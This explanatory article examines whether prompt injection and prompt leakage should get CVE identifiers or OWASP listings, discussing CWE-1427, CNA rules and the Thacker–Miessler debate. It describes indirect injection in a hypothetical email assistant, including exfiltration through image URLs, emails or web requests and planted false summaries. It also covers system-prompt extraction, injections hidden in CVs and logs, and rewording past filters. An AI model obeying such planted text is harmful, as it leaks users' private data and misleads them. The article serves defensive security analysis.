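# Should prompt injection and prompt leakage receive CVE identifiers and OWASP risk listings, and what do the listings achieve?

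## What are prompt injection and prompt leakage, and what do CVE records and OWASP lists record?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies input that makes the model follow instructions that neither the software's developer nor its user intended. Prompt leakage occurs when someone gets to read the instructions that the developer gave the model and meant to keep hidden.

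Few people in computer security doubt that prompt injection and prompt leakage occur, but they disagree about where to record them. The main public register of software flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, assigns a number to each separate flaw in a product. It developed around mistakes in code that a vendor can find and fix. Prompt injection and prompt leakage come from the way language models read text, so a vendor may block one route without removing the cause. Some security teams still want a CVE number for each such flaw, while others would cover the subject only in lists of general risks, the best known of which comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP).

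### One email assistant, three outcomes

As a hypothetical example, a company sells an email assistant as a hosted service, running it on its own servers so that customers install nothing. Users ask it in ordinary language to find a message or summarize the morning's mail. For each request, the service sends the model a single long text. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as how formal to be, which requests to refuse, and which unreleased feature not to mention. Users normally never see this prompt. The user's question and the relevant emails follow it. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, searches the mailbox and shows the answer in a window that can load images from the web.

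When a user types a request that gets the model to recite its system prompt, the request is a prompt injection and the resulting disclosure is prompt leakage. The injection is called direct because the user wrote the input. What the user gains depends on what the developer put in the prompt. A database password is far more useful to them than rules about tone. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01* treated revealing the system prompt as a form of direct injection, but OWASP later gave leakage its own entry.

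The other two outcomes begin with a stranger who has no account with the service and knows only the user's email address. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the stranger sends the user a message containing a passage meant for the model. The user doesn't have to notice the passage. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* points out that injected text can work even when no human could see it, as long as the model parses it. Some days later the user asks for a summary, the service copies the stranger's message into the prompt with all the others, and the model follows the passage.

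In the mild case, the model writes a false summary, for example that the user's bank has requested a payment when it hasn't. In the severe case, the passage leads the model to leak private mail by ending its answer with an image whose web address points to the stranger's server and contains a few lines of a confidential email. To show the image, the window has to request that address, which sends the lines to the stranger. The user sees at most an empty picture frame.

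*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a prompt injection in recruiting, in which a candidate hides a line of text in a CV and the model that screens applications approves the CV. David C explains that a model receives one run of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Nothing in that process marks one part of the text as instructions and another as material to work on.

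Developers can prevent older injection attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. They use parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the submitted text as a command. David C sees no equivalent defence for language models and thinks it quite possible that there will never be one. He advises concentrating on ordinary, deterministic software that limits what the model can do when an injection succeeds.

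That advice works better for some of the email assistant's problems than for others. The company can block its window from loading images from unknown servers, so the stranger can't get data out that way even if the model still follows every planted instruction. It can also remove the password from the system prompt, so a leak would still be possible but mostly harmless. The company has no similar fix for the wrong summary, because the product has to read strangers' mail and summarize it.

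### What one entry stands for

Three public catalogues could hold some part of this story, and they differ in what a single entry describes.

| Catalogue | One entry stands for | Who runs it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | One flaw in one product (or in code that several products share) | MITRE, with US government sponsorship; hundreds of other organisations assign numbers | Vendors, security staff, researchers, and the scanning tools they use |
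| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | One type of flaw | MITRE, with outside contributors | Tool developers, security researchers, testers |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | One category of risk | OWASP, with volunteer experts | Developers, architects, security managers |

The CVE programme dates from 1999, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains the programme, and the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsor it. People use the abbreviation loosely, and the CVE Program's *Terminology* marks "CVE" on its own as ambiguous. A CVE identifier is a number, such as CVE-2026-90970, and a CVE record is the published entry that describes the flaw with that number.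 The list is growing fast. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reported more than 67,000 new CVEs that year by 18 September.

CWE sits one level up. A weakness is a type of flaw that can turn up in many products. A vulnerability, by the definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. (Which of the two words suits prompt injection is itself in dispute.)

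Prompt injection has had a CWE entry since November 2024. MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. The entry describes the consequences as "entirely contextual", ranging from a chatbot producing offensive text to an attacker running programs when the harness passes the model's output to a code interpreter. Its real cases include an email-analysis product that a malicious user could force to reveal its built-in system prompts.

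In one of the entry's examples, an application takes two CWE numbers from a user and asks a model to explain the difference between them. A user who adds a sentence after the second number gets pirate verse along with the explanation. MITRE suggests adding a line of code that rejects anything except a well-formed number. This works because the application expects input in a fixed format, but it would not work for the email assistant, since an email may contain any sentence. MITRE also notes, for people classifying flaws, that indirect injection may have a different root cause and so need a different CWE number, which means the type of the assistant's flaw is still open to debate.

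### From a report to a patch

Suppose a researcher discovers the image trick in the email assistant and reports it to the company. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation permitted to number flaws within an agreed scope, can assign a CVE identifier. CISA (2025) counted more than 460 CNAs, and many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA whose scope fits best gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, so the researcher's request often goes to the company that makes the flawed product.

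If the company is not a CNA, MITRE can act as a CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers that the vendor apply, but it accepts a valid request from the discoverer when the vendor is unwilling or cannot be reached. The applicant must supply at least the type of problem, the vendor, the product name, the version, a description and a web reference. MITRE warns that leaving any of these out may delay the request.

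The CNA then decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. If it does, the CNA reserves an identifier and must publish the record within 72 hours of making that identifier public. The record must identify at least one product that is or may be affected and give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE number. It must also describe the flaw in English prose and link to at least one public source other than itself. If the product exists only on the vendor's servers, as the email assistant does, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

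How long a flaw takes to receive a CVE identifier depends heavily on who handles it. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), Eylam Milner of Echo, which is itself a CNA, says some flaws receive identifiers almost immediately and others after weeks or months.

The record next receives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines ratings of how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage follows. The CNA may supply this score itself. The record also appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, typically within an hour of publication. NVD staff add the information customers need to use the record: a CVSS score if there is none, a CWE number, and a list of affected products in a standard format that software can compare with an inventory of what an organisation has installed.

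Until recently the NVD aimed to do this for every record. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April NIST (2026) announced that it would concentrate on flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software. Every other record still appears in the database, but it is labelled "lowest priority" and has no date for further work. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had given one. When a vendor assigns CVE identifiers to its own flaws and scores them, its score is now the only one unless somebody asks NIST for another.

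Customers' scanners and prioritisation tools take in this data automatically. A scanner compares the products and versions in the records with those on the company's machines and reports matches to the people who install updates. NIST's guide notes that neither MITRE nor the CNAs help to patch the flaws on the list. Cian Heasley of the security firm Acumen Cyber told IT Pro that better data does not shorten anyone's queue of pending updates.

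SC Media's *GitLab warns of critical AI Gateway vulnerability allowing command execution* describes CVE-2026-90970, a flaw in the service that connects GitLab's software development platform to language models. A logged-in user with basic privileges and access to GitLab's agent features could break out of the sandbox that confines prompt templates and run commands on the machine. GitLab released versions 19.2.4, 19.3.2 and 19.4.1 and urged customers who run their own copy to update immediately. Customers of the cloud version were already protected.

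By that description, the flaw looks closer to ordinary code injection than to a model following a planted instruction, which is probably part of why it suits the format. It has fixed versions, and the customer can act on the record. A record for the email assistant would differ because the company would change its own servers, and a customer's scanner would have no installed version to check.

### What an OWASP entry contains

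OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes several Top 10 lists. Its list for applications built on language models first appeared in 2023. OWASP (2026) wrote the current edition, released in August, for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. Most of them are deciding how to build or buy a system, whereas the typical reader of a CVE record maintains one that is already running.

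SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. "Hidden context exposure", called "system prompt leakage" until this edition, ranks eighth. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the new name covers any material in the model's input that users do not normally see and an attacker can read back.

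A single event can fall under several OWASP categories. When the email assistant sends a confidential message to a stranger, the event involves prompt injection, the disclosure of sensitive information, and arguably excessive agency, which is the risk that comes from letting a model act more freely than its task requires. A CNA would try to determine how many separate flaws the event involved and assign each one a single CVE identifier.

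OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* is a typical OWASP risk listing. It gives a general description, four kinds of exposure, four groups of precautions and two attack scenarios, one of which involves a system prompt that contains login credentials. It does not identify an affected product, a version or a vendor responsible for a fix. The closest it comes is a few links at the end to collections of leaked prompts and to a leaked prompt from OpenAI's voice mode.

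A developer designing the email assistant could learn from this entry to keep passwords out of the system prompt and enforce permissions outside the model. The 2026 edition also maps its risks to CWE, so the developer could go from a category of risk to a type of flaw, and then to CVE records with the same CWE number. The entry is much less useful to an administrator whose company already uses the assistant, because it contains no information about whether this particular product leaks and nothing a scanner could match. OWASP also can't mark the entry as fixed when one vendor repairs its product, because the risk remains in others.

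## Is prompt injection a vulnerability or a weakness?

CVE records describe vulnerabilities and CWE entries describe weaknesses, so the choice of catalogue for prompt injection depends partly on which term fits it. Two security researchers who are friends argued the point in blog posts a day apart in November 2025. They agree about how the attack works and about most of what developers should do, but a security team would keep different records depending on whose view it followed.

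### The argument that injection is a delivery route

Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, used to treat prompt injection as a flaw in its own right, but he argues against that view in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*. He reasons that many useful applications have to read text from strangers, and developers may have no way to stop a model from following instructions in that text. But the harm comes from what the application then lets the model do, and developers can change that. He therefore thinks the flaw to report and fix is usually the model's freedom to act, and he estimates that this is true in around 95% of cases.

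Thacker bases his examples on flaws he has found and sets them in an application much like the email assistant. An attacker emails the victim a note addressed to the AI. When the victim later asks for a summary of recent mail, the summary reaches the attacker, along with a login code if the attacker requested one in the note. Thacker describes three ways this information can reach the attacker.

| How the summary gets out | Thacker's fix |
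|---|---|
| The model writes it into the address of an image, which the victim's browser loads | Ask the user before loading anything external, or load images only from a few trusted sites |
| The model emails it to the attacker | Make the user approve every outgoing message |
| The model requests a web page whose address contains it | Forbid web requests, or ask the user first, or fetch only addresses that the user supplied |

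None of these fixes is meant to stop the model from obeying the note. Thacker also recommends rules in the system prompt against following instructions in outside content, but he expects attackers to get past them.

In the other 5% or so of cases, Thacker thinks prompt injection should probably count as a vulnerability by itself. For example, a company might have a model read its security logs and raise alerts. An attacker who can get text into the logs can tell the model to ignore a real intrusion. No permission check will catch the missing alert, because the model is allowed to stay silent. A person could review everything the model passes over, but then the company would hardly need the model. Thacker suggests little beyond better instructions, filters and training, and accepting the remaining risk.

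The weak point in this argument is the phrase "root cause". An assistant that can send email isn't faulty if it sends only what its user wants. It becomes dangerous when a stranger can also steer it, and the developer can stop the attack by removing either condition. Thacker uses "vulnerability" for the condition that developers know how to remove. That is a sensible way to decide what to work on, but it makes the classification depend on which defences exist. If a new model reliably ignored planted instructions, the same attack would have a different root cause under this rule.

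### The argument that accepted risk is still a vulnerability

Daniel Miessler (2025) replied the next day in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*. He first restates the opposing view with an analogy of a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden. In this analogy, the hose only delivers the attack, and the vulnerability is the plants' susceptibility to poison. Miessler finds this compelling but thinks it leaves out part of what a defender has to assess, which is the total risk to the system.

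Miessler's own analogy is the Pope, who has to walk through crowds. Being within reach of thousands of people is a vulnerability, whatever weapon an attacker might bring, and it remains one even though the Pope accepts it as part of the job. Similarly, applications built on language models have to accept human language, which can carry commands. Their owners may have to live with this vulnerability, at least for now, but Miessler doesn't want them to dismiss it.

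Miessler thinks that calling a Pope's proximity to crowds mere exposure, and reserving "vulnerability" for flaws such as poor screening or missing bulletproof glass, discourages people from looking for alternatives. Planners who call the proximity a vulnerability may consider a body double or a hologram, and developers who call the model's confusion a vulnerability may look for new designs, such as cryptographically signed instructions or hardware that separates instructions from data. Miessler also calls it a category error to object that a Pope can avoid crowds whereas a model can't avoid language. The goal belongs to the application, the model is only one component, and the developer could in principle reach the same goal with a different one.

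He also argues that anyone who calls SQL injection (CWE-89) a vulnerability, as everyone does, should call prompt injection one too. SQL injection arises because a database treats a user's text as part of a command. Similarly, in prompt injection, a model treats a user's text as an instruction.

The Pope analogy depends on defining "vulnerability" very broadly, as any feature that attackers can use and that adds to the overall risk. That definition suits someone assessing a whole system. It doesn't help distinguish between products, because every application that gives a model outside text has the feature, including a carefully built one in which a successful injection achieves almost nothing. The CVE Program's narrower definition requires an instance in a product that someone can exploit to cause damage.

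The argument from consistency doesn't settle whether every application open to prompt injection contains a separate vulnerability. CWE-89 identifies SQL injection as a type of weakness, and individual products with the flaw get their own CVE identifiers. Treating prompt injection the same way would mean giving it a CWE number, and it had already had one for a year when Miessler wrote.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

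An online shop might let customers type an order number to see their order. A carelessly written program pastes whatever they type between two quotation marks in a database command, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '1001'`. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after the x ends the value early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. It now returns every row in which the order number is x or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the attacker sees everybody's orders.

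With a parameterised query, the program first sends the database the command with a placeholder for the order number. The database works out the command's structure from that alone. The customer's text arrives separately, as a value to compare with the numbers in the table. The database looks for an order whose number is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type, because the database never searches the value for commands.

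A language model does not settle the structure of a request before it reads the data. Chat systems put markers around the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved documents, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence. Training teaches the model to give some text more weight, but nothing outside the model enforces the difference. David C lists the main lines of research: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize real instructions over text in the data that resembles them, and marking the data more clearly. In his view, all of them try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

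On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a passage with the same complaint about several proposed defences: attackers include delimiters when developers use them to separate the data, and claim authority when models rank instructions by authority. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, also attributes prompt injection to a basic limitation of current language models, in a report it announced in April (CIS, 2026).

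Miessler doesn't dispute any of this. In a note to his post, he calls prompt injection much worse than SQL injection because human language has no equivalent of a parameterised query. He also recalls that when he asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether a solution was near, Altman said it would probably take a fundamental advance in computer science.

Miessler concludes from this comparison that the same confusion deserves the same label. But David C considers the comparison dangerous, because developers who think of SQL injection will expect an equivalent fix and may believe they have found one. He would rather call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an attacker who lacks them tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. The email assistant fits because it can read the user's whole mailbox and the stranger can't.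 Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't repair a language model in this way. Some risk will therefore remain whatever product a company buys, and the company has to manage it through design and operation.

One rule he recommends is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under a strict version, the email assistant would have to summarize each message in a separate request, so that the stranger's text never shared a prompt with anyone else's mail. The image trick could then no longer steal confidential email. The stranger could still make the model summarize the stranger's own message falsely, but couldn't easily alter its summary of the bank's message.

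David C also draws on the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults that have made it rare in websites. He thinks a similar wave of breaches may follow if companies build language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection. Prompt injection may not become rare in the same way, however, because the better defaults for databases included a real cure, and prompt injection has no known equivalent.

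He calls prompt injection a "class of vulnerability" throughout, which is roughly a weakness in CWE's terms, so his wording is not clear support for Miessler. His practical advice, to assume that some injections will succeed and limit their consequences, is close to Thacker's.

David C's analysis supports treating prompt injection as an unsolved weakness that developers should design around. It doesn't show that tracking is unnecessary, because a weakness with no general solution may still produce specific flaws that developers can fix. Thacker's table contains three such flaws.

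### What CWE-1427 settles

Prompt injection is now a recognised type of weakness, listed as CWE-1427. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted an entry for it on 21 June 2024. MITRE combined this with parts of two submissions that other contributors had made in March and August 2023, and CWE's working group on AI gave feedback over several meetings. CWE-1427 was the only new AI-related weakness that MITRE announced with version 4.16 of the CWE catalogue in November 2024.

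MITRE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Neutralizing input means making it safe for the component that will process it. MITRE attributes the model's confusion to the way the product constructs its prompts, which places the fault in the application and makes it sound like a mistake that a careful developer would have avoided. But MITRE also acknowledges that models treat all instructions as legitimate and often have no way to recognise a malicious one.

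Among its recommended precautions, MITRE rates the effectiveness of sanitizing users' input as "High" and that of constructing prompts so that the model can tell input from instructions as "Moderate". The high rating suits MITRE's own example, where the application expects two CWE numbers, but David C's warning about endless rewording suggests that sanitizing may be less effective for an email assistant.

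The CWE hierarchy places the entry under command injection, which MITRE's *CWE-77* defines as a failure to neutralize "special elements" that could change a command on its way to another component, such as the semicolon that ends an operating-system command or the ampersands that join two. MITRE includes prompts because a prompt effectively acts as a command to the chatbot. However, a planted instruction needs no special elements. A sentence telling the model to send the summary somewhere uses the same kinds of words and punctuation as any other email. The usual treatment for command injection is to accept only input that matches a strict specification, which works only where the input is narrow enough to specify.

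MITRE distinguishes the weakness from the attack. CWE-1427 lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate term, with the comment that it is an attack-oriented name for modifying prompts, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". A related entry, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check a generative model's output. In the April 2025 version of that entry, MITRE described prompt injection as "an attack that works against many different weaknesses". It added that many real cases looked like ordinary injection in which the harmful input arrived through a model. MITRE compared them to second-order SQL injection, where an attacker first gets text stored in a database and the application later pastes it into a command.

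That is fairly close to Thacker's view, and the latest edition of the catalogue takes the same approach to older flaws. In CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, MITRE dropped the nickname "Command Injection" from the official name of CWE-77 and kept it as an attack-focused alternate term. MITRE's list of changes shows that CWE-89 also has a new name without the words "SQL injection". These changes slightly weaken Miessler's precedent, because the catalogue he cites defines the weakness as the failure to neutralize input and treats injection as the attack that exploits it.

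CWE's concept of a chain accommodates both men's positions. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (2026) defines a chain as a set of weaknesses that an attacker must reach one after another to produce an exploitable vulnerability. Two of the real cases listed under CWE-1427 are chains. In one, a library that turns questions into database queries let users alter the prompt it used for drawing charts (CWE-1427), then ran whatever code the model wrote (CWE-94, code injection). By this definition, the library's vulnerability is the whole sequence, and Miessler is focusing on the first weakness in it while Thacker is focusing on the last.

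In April 2026, MITRE added a guided view called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* to version 4.20 of its CWE catalogue. Only four of the view's 17 weaknesses are specific to AI. The other 13 are familiar software flaws, such as a missing authorization check or a program that runs with more privileges than it needs (for which "excessive agency" is now an alternate term). MITRE writes there that common attacks on AI are still difficult to tell apart from the underlying weaknesses, and that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities come down to weaknesses found in most kinds of software. It also considers the line between instructions and data less important for CWE than for AI research, because CWE classifies insecure behaviour whether it comes from code, configuration or data. A product that sends private mail to a stranger therefore behaves insecurely whether or not the model could distinguish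 instructions from data. This weakens both sides of the argument about SQL injection.

CWE-1427 has changed little, and its name and description have stayed the same. MITRE updated the references in September 2025. In December 2025 it revised the list of real cases and the field that records whether the weakness arises alone or as a result of others, which now allows both. In April 2026 it changed the entry's relationships to other entries. Version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses and made major changes to 1,179 entries, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), but it changed only the worked examples in CWE-1427.

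By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427. MITRE permits the use of CWE-1427 for real vulnerabilities and explains how to choose between it and other weakness types. But MITRE doesn't say how much a planted instruction must achieve before a product counts as vulnerable, so the assigners had to decide for themselves whether each product contained a vulnerability.

### What the label changes for the email assistant

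Both arguments would lead the company to remove any database password from the leaked system prompt and probably leave rules about tone alone. Thacker's reasoning focuses on what the user gained. If the prompt contained a password, the bug is that the password was there, and if it contained only rules about tone, there may be nothing to fix. Miessler would consider the model's unreliability when assessing the system in either case.

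The leak through an image is the first route in Thacker's table, and again no one disputes the immediate fix, which is to block the images.

The false summary resembles the case of the security logs. Users could check the original messages, but the product exists to spare them that work. Thacker would probably count the false summary among his exceptions, at least where people act on it without looking further, and Miessler counts it as a vulnerability anyway. It would then be the only one of the three outcomes that both call a vulnerability, and it is also the only one the company can't remove. A system for tracking fixes is poorly suited to such a flaw, because the entry would stay open for as long as the product summarized strangers' mail.

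Their disagreement matters in practice when several reports arrive together. Suppose three researchers each report one of the three routes in Thacker's table. A company that files everything under "prompt injection" may mark two of the reports as duplicates, which Thacker says has been happening to him and other bounty hunters. The company then pays only one researcher. More seriously, it may regard all three reports as closed once it has blocked the images, even though the model can still email the summary to an attacker. Thacker advises naming each report after its result, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

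Miessler accepts this for bounty programmes. He notes that people have been submitting prompt injections without explaining what an attacker could do with them, which causes trouble for the staff who sort the reports. He thinks a report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because bounty programmes are for specific, acute problems, whereas a company's own security engineers have to consider everything. So on individual bug reports the two hardly differ except in vocabulary.

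They differ on what should happen after the fix. By Thacker's reasoning, the item about images closes when the window stops loading them, but by Miessler's, a further item stays open because the model still obeys planted text. Suppose the company later lets the assistant send calendar invitations to people outside the organisation. A standing entry would remind the team to check before release whether invitations can carry stolen text too, which a closed ticket about images would not do. This seems a better argument for Miessler's position than the Pope example. However, the standing entry wouldn't change even after a year of good repairs, so a customer couldn't use it to judge whether this assistant is safer than a competitor's.

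The choice also affects who has to act. If the flaw lies in how the model reads, more of the responsibility falls on the model's maker, and every application built on that model inherits the problem. NVIDIA has argued against giving CVE identifiers to models. If the flaw lies in a window that loads any image, the company that sells the assistant can fix it on its own. Thacker's way of dividing the problem gives that company more to do, and his fixes have a drawback, since an email assistant is less useful when the user must approve every outgoing message.

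Neither label helps much with the false summary. David C's advice is more useful. He suggests that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. An assistant that helps someone catch up on newsletters can probably tolerate an occasional false summary planted by a stranger, but one that an accounts department relies on to choose which invoices to pay probably can't. Its developer would do better to take the payee and amount from a verified record than from the model's summary.

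## When do the CVE rules allow an identifier for a prompt-level flaw?

The rules for CNAs contain no clause on prompt injection or leaked system prompts. The CVE Program expects a CNA to handle such a report like any other, by deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, whether that vulnerability should have an identifier, and how many identifiers to assign. Version 4.2.0 of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026, and none of the significant changes listed in its revision history is specific to AI.

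In the CVE Program's rules, "MUST" marks an obligation, "SHOULD" a recommendation and "MAY" a free choice. Most of the clauses that matter for a prompt-level flaw use "SHOULD", so a vendor often doesn't clearly break a rule by declining to assign an identifier to a flaw that seems to qualify.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Part of the CVE Program's definition fits prompt injection fairly well. It describes a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. The email assistant can therefore qualify without a faulty line of code. Its maker also doesn't need to have promised in writing that strangers can't read users' mail, because anyone who buys an email product assumes it.

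CNAs should not classify a flaw as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The CVE Program's examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, reduced availability of a target, and other violations of security policy. An injection that sends confidential mail to a stranger clearly has a security impact, while one that only makes a chatbot answer in verse does not.

The false summary is harder to classify. The stranger has altered what the user reads, which may count as damage to integrity under the definition, but has gained no access to anything, and the mailbox still works. The rules give no guidance on whether the definition covers the integrity of a model's answer, so two CNAs could reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

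Version 4.2.0 has longer guidance on insecure default settings, which affects the image trick if the assistant's window loads images from any server unless the customer turns this off. The CNA should treat that default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation or causes surprising behaviour that the vendor has barely documented. A CNA may decide otherwise about a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. This exception covers configuration settings, and no customer can switch off the model's tendency to obey planted text, so a vendor could not use the exception by warning that the assistant can follow instructions in emails.

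The company might instead respond to the image trick by filtering incoming mail for suspicious phrases, and a researcher might then get past the filter by rewording the message. Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, evading a detector did not normally count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product failed to detect a specific pattern despite an explicit claim that it would. Under the 2026 rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence should not count unless, for example, the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

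A vendor could therefore refuse a new identifier each time somebody rewords an attack. That seems reasonable for the filter, but it doesn't resolve the original report, because the window still sends mail to strangers. David C's doubts about phrase filters would also support calling this filter fundamentally ineffective.

### When a vulnerability should have an identifier

A CNA with reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a product within its scope should assign an identifier if the flaw is public or likely to become public. A researcher who plans to publish a blog post about the image trick therefore gives the company a reason to assign one, however little harm the trick does.

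When nobody else plans to publish the flaw, the company should disclose it and assign an identifier if it could cause significant harm or if other people need to act or assess their own risk. If neither is true, the company may fix the flaw without disclosing it. It then can't assign an identifier, because a CNA must not assign one to a flaw that it expects to stay secret.

These conditions matter most for hosted services, where customers have no update to install. The case for an identifier then depends on the harm or on customers' need to assess risk. For example, a law firm whose staff used the assistant while the image trick worked would want to know which weeks were affected and whether any client's mail had leaked.

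The CVE Program adopted this approach in its 2024 rewrite of the rules. In a message explaining the changes, the program's secretariat told CNAs that "nothing is automatically out of bounds", including cloud services and AI. It advised them to lean towards assigning an identifier to a sufficiently harmful flaw that might become public, whether or not customers had to act. But it added that the CNA still decides what "significant harm" means. The secretariat also encouraged every company to become a CNA and number its own flaws so that it could "control the message".

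The CVE rules contain few absolute prohibitions, but one is that a CNA must not refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. A vendor therefore can't have a policy of never assigning identifiers to flaws in its AI products. It could probably still have a policy that prompt injection isn't a vulnerability, because that is a judgment about a type of flaw, which the prohibition doesn't clearly cover.

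CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, so the lack of a general cure for prompt injection doesn't rule out an identifier either. If a fix turns out to be incomplete, the CNA may assign a new identifier or keep using the old one. This could happen, for example, if the company blocks images from unknown servers but an attacker finds a trusted server that forwards the data.

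### How many identifiers one attack needs

Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign separate identifiers to flaws that can be fixed independently. If the assistant can leak a summary through all three of Thacker's routes (loading an image, sending an email or requesting a web page), this rule suggests three identifiers, because blocking images, for example, would not stop leaks by email.

However, CNAs should treat conditions that depend on each other as a single vulnerability. In the CVE Program's example, a program writes past the end of its allotted memory (a buffer overflow) only after a number has grown too large for its storage. The model's compliance with injected instructions and the window's image loading are a similar pair, since neither leaks mail without the other. Under this rule, the assistant has three such pairs, and the model's compliance is part of each.

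If the company could train that obedience away, one fix would close all three routes, and a single identifier might be enough. No one knows how to do that reliably, so three identifiers seem to fit the rules better. But a CNA that is unsure whether two problems have independent fixes should assign only one, so a cautious vendor could defend either number.

Counting is harder when several companies build assistants on the same model. Products that are vulnerable because they share code must share an identifier. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, the CNA must consider whether that functionality can be used securely. If so, each vulnerable implementation must have its own identifier; otherwise, one identifier must cover them all.

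With the image trick, a developer can use the same model securely by blocking the images, so each assistant that fails to block them gets its own identifier. The false summary is different. If David C is right that some risk remains in any product that reads strangers' text, there may be no fully secure way to have a model summarize such text. If a CNA also considers the false summary a vulnerability, the clause, read literally, would require a single identifier covering everyone's assistant. That record would look much like a CWE entry, and no single vendor could close it. The clause probably wasn't meant for this situation. A CNA that is uncertain whether a secure way exists should assign separate identifiers, and that is the likely outcome in practice.

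### When the vendor refuses

A vendor that is a CNA gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, and it can refuse. If it does, the researcher's options depend on whether the flaw is already public.

If a vendor refuses to assign an identifier to a public flaw, has announced in advance that it won't, or leaves a request unanswered for 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A vendor therefore can't prevent prompt injections from receiving identifiers just by publishing a policy against assigning them.

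If a flaw isn't public, a researcher who is told it isn't a vulnerability has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure. If the vendor accepts that the flaw is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an identifier, a 2026 change lets some requesters skip the dispute. A requester that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope can assign the identifier or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. The fixed deadline for overriding a refusal applies only to public flaws, which gives a frustrated researcher some reason to publish first.

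Another new clause in version 4.2.0 may help bug bounty hunters. It requires a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict assigning or publishing it. A vendor that accepts reports only through a bounty programme with strict secrecy terms would effectively give up its right of first refusal.

The CVE Board governs the CVE Program and approves its rules. Its minutes of 7 January 2026 describe one refusal, without naming the product. A vendor didn't consider the issue a researcher reported to be a vulnerability. A second CNA took the case to MITRE, which put the two organisations in touch, and the second CNA eventually published the record itself. Participants discussing the case clarified that the 72-hour expectation for assignment begins only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. With prompt injection, that determination is usually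 in dispute, so the expectation gives a researcher little protection against a vendor that hasn't decided.

Anyone may dispute a published record, and a CNA that marks one as disputed must explain why in the record. Some records stay disputed indefinitely. In October 2025 some Board members suggested letting a group with varied perspectives make final decisions, while others preferred to leave both positions on the record so that customers could judge. For something like the false summary, a customer would probably learn more from a disputed record with both positions on it than from no record.

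### The guidance that CNAs are still waiting for

The CVE Board began to consider AI before it adopted the 2024 rules. At a workshop, participants used the proposed rules to sort examples of AI "vulnerabilities". According to the Board's notes, they concluded that there was no reason not to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models.

A few extra meetings on the subject then became a standing discussion. According to the CVE Board's minutes of 21 August 2024, members asked whether they should have voted on this new AI Working Group and requested a charter so that they could. By the Board's meeting of 8 January 2025, the group was drafting a document on CVE assignment. Once the Board agreed on it, the document would guide what the CVE Program told CNAs.

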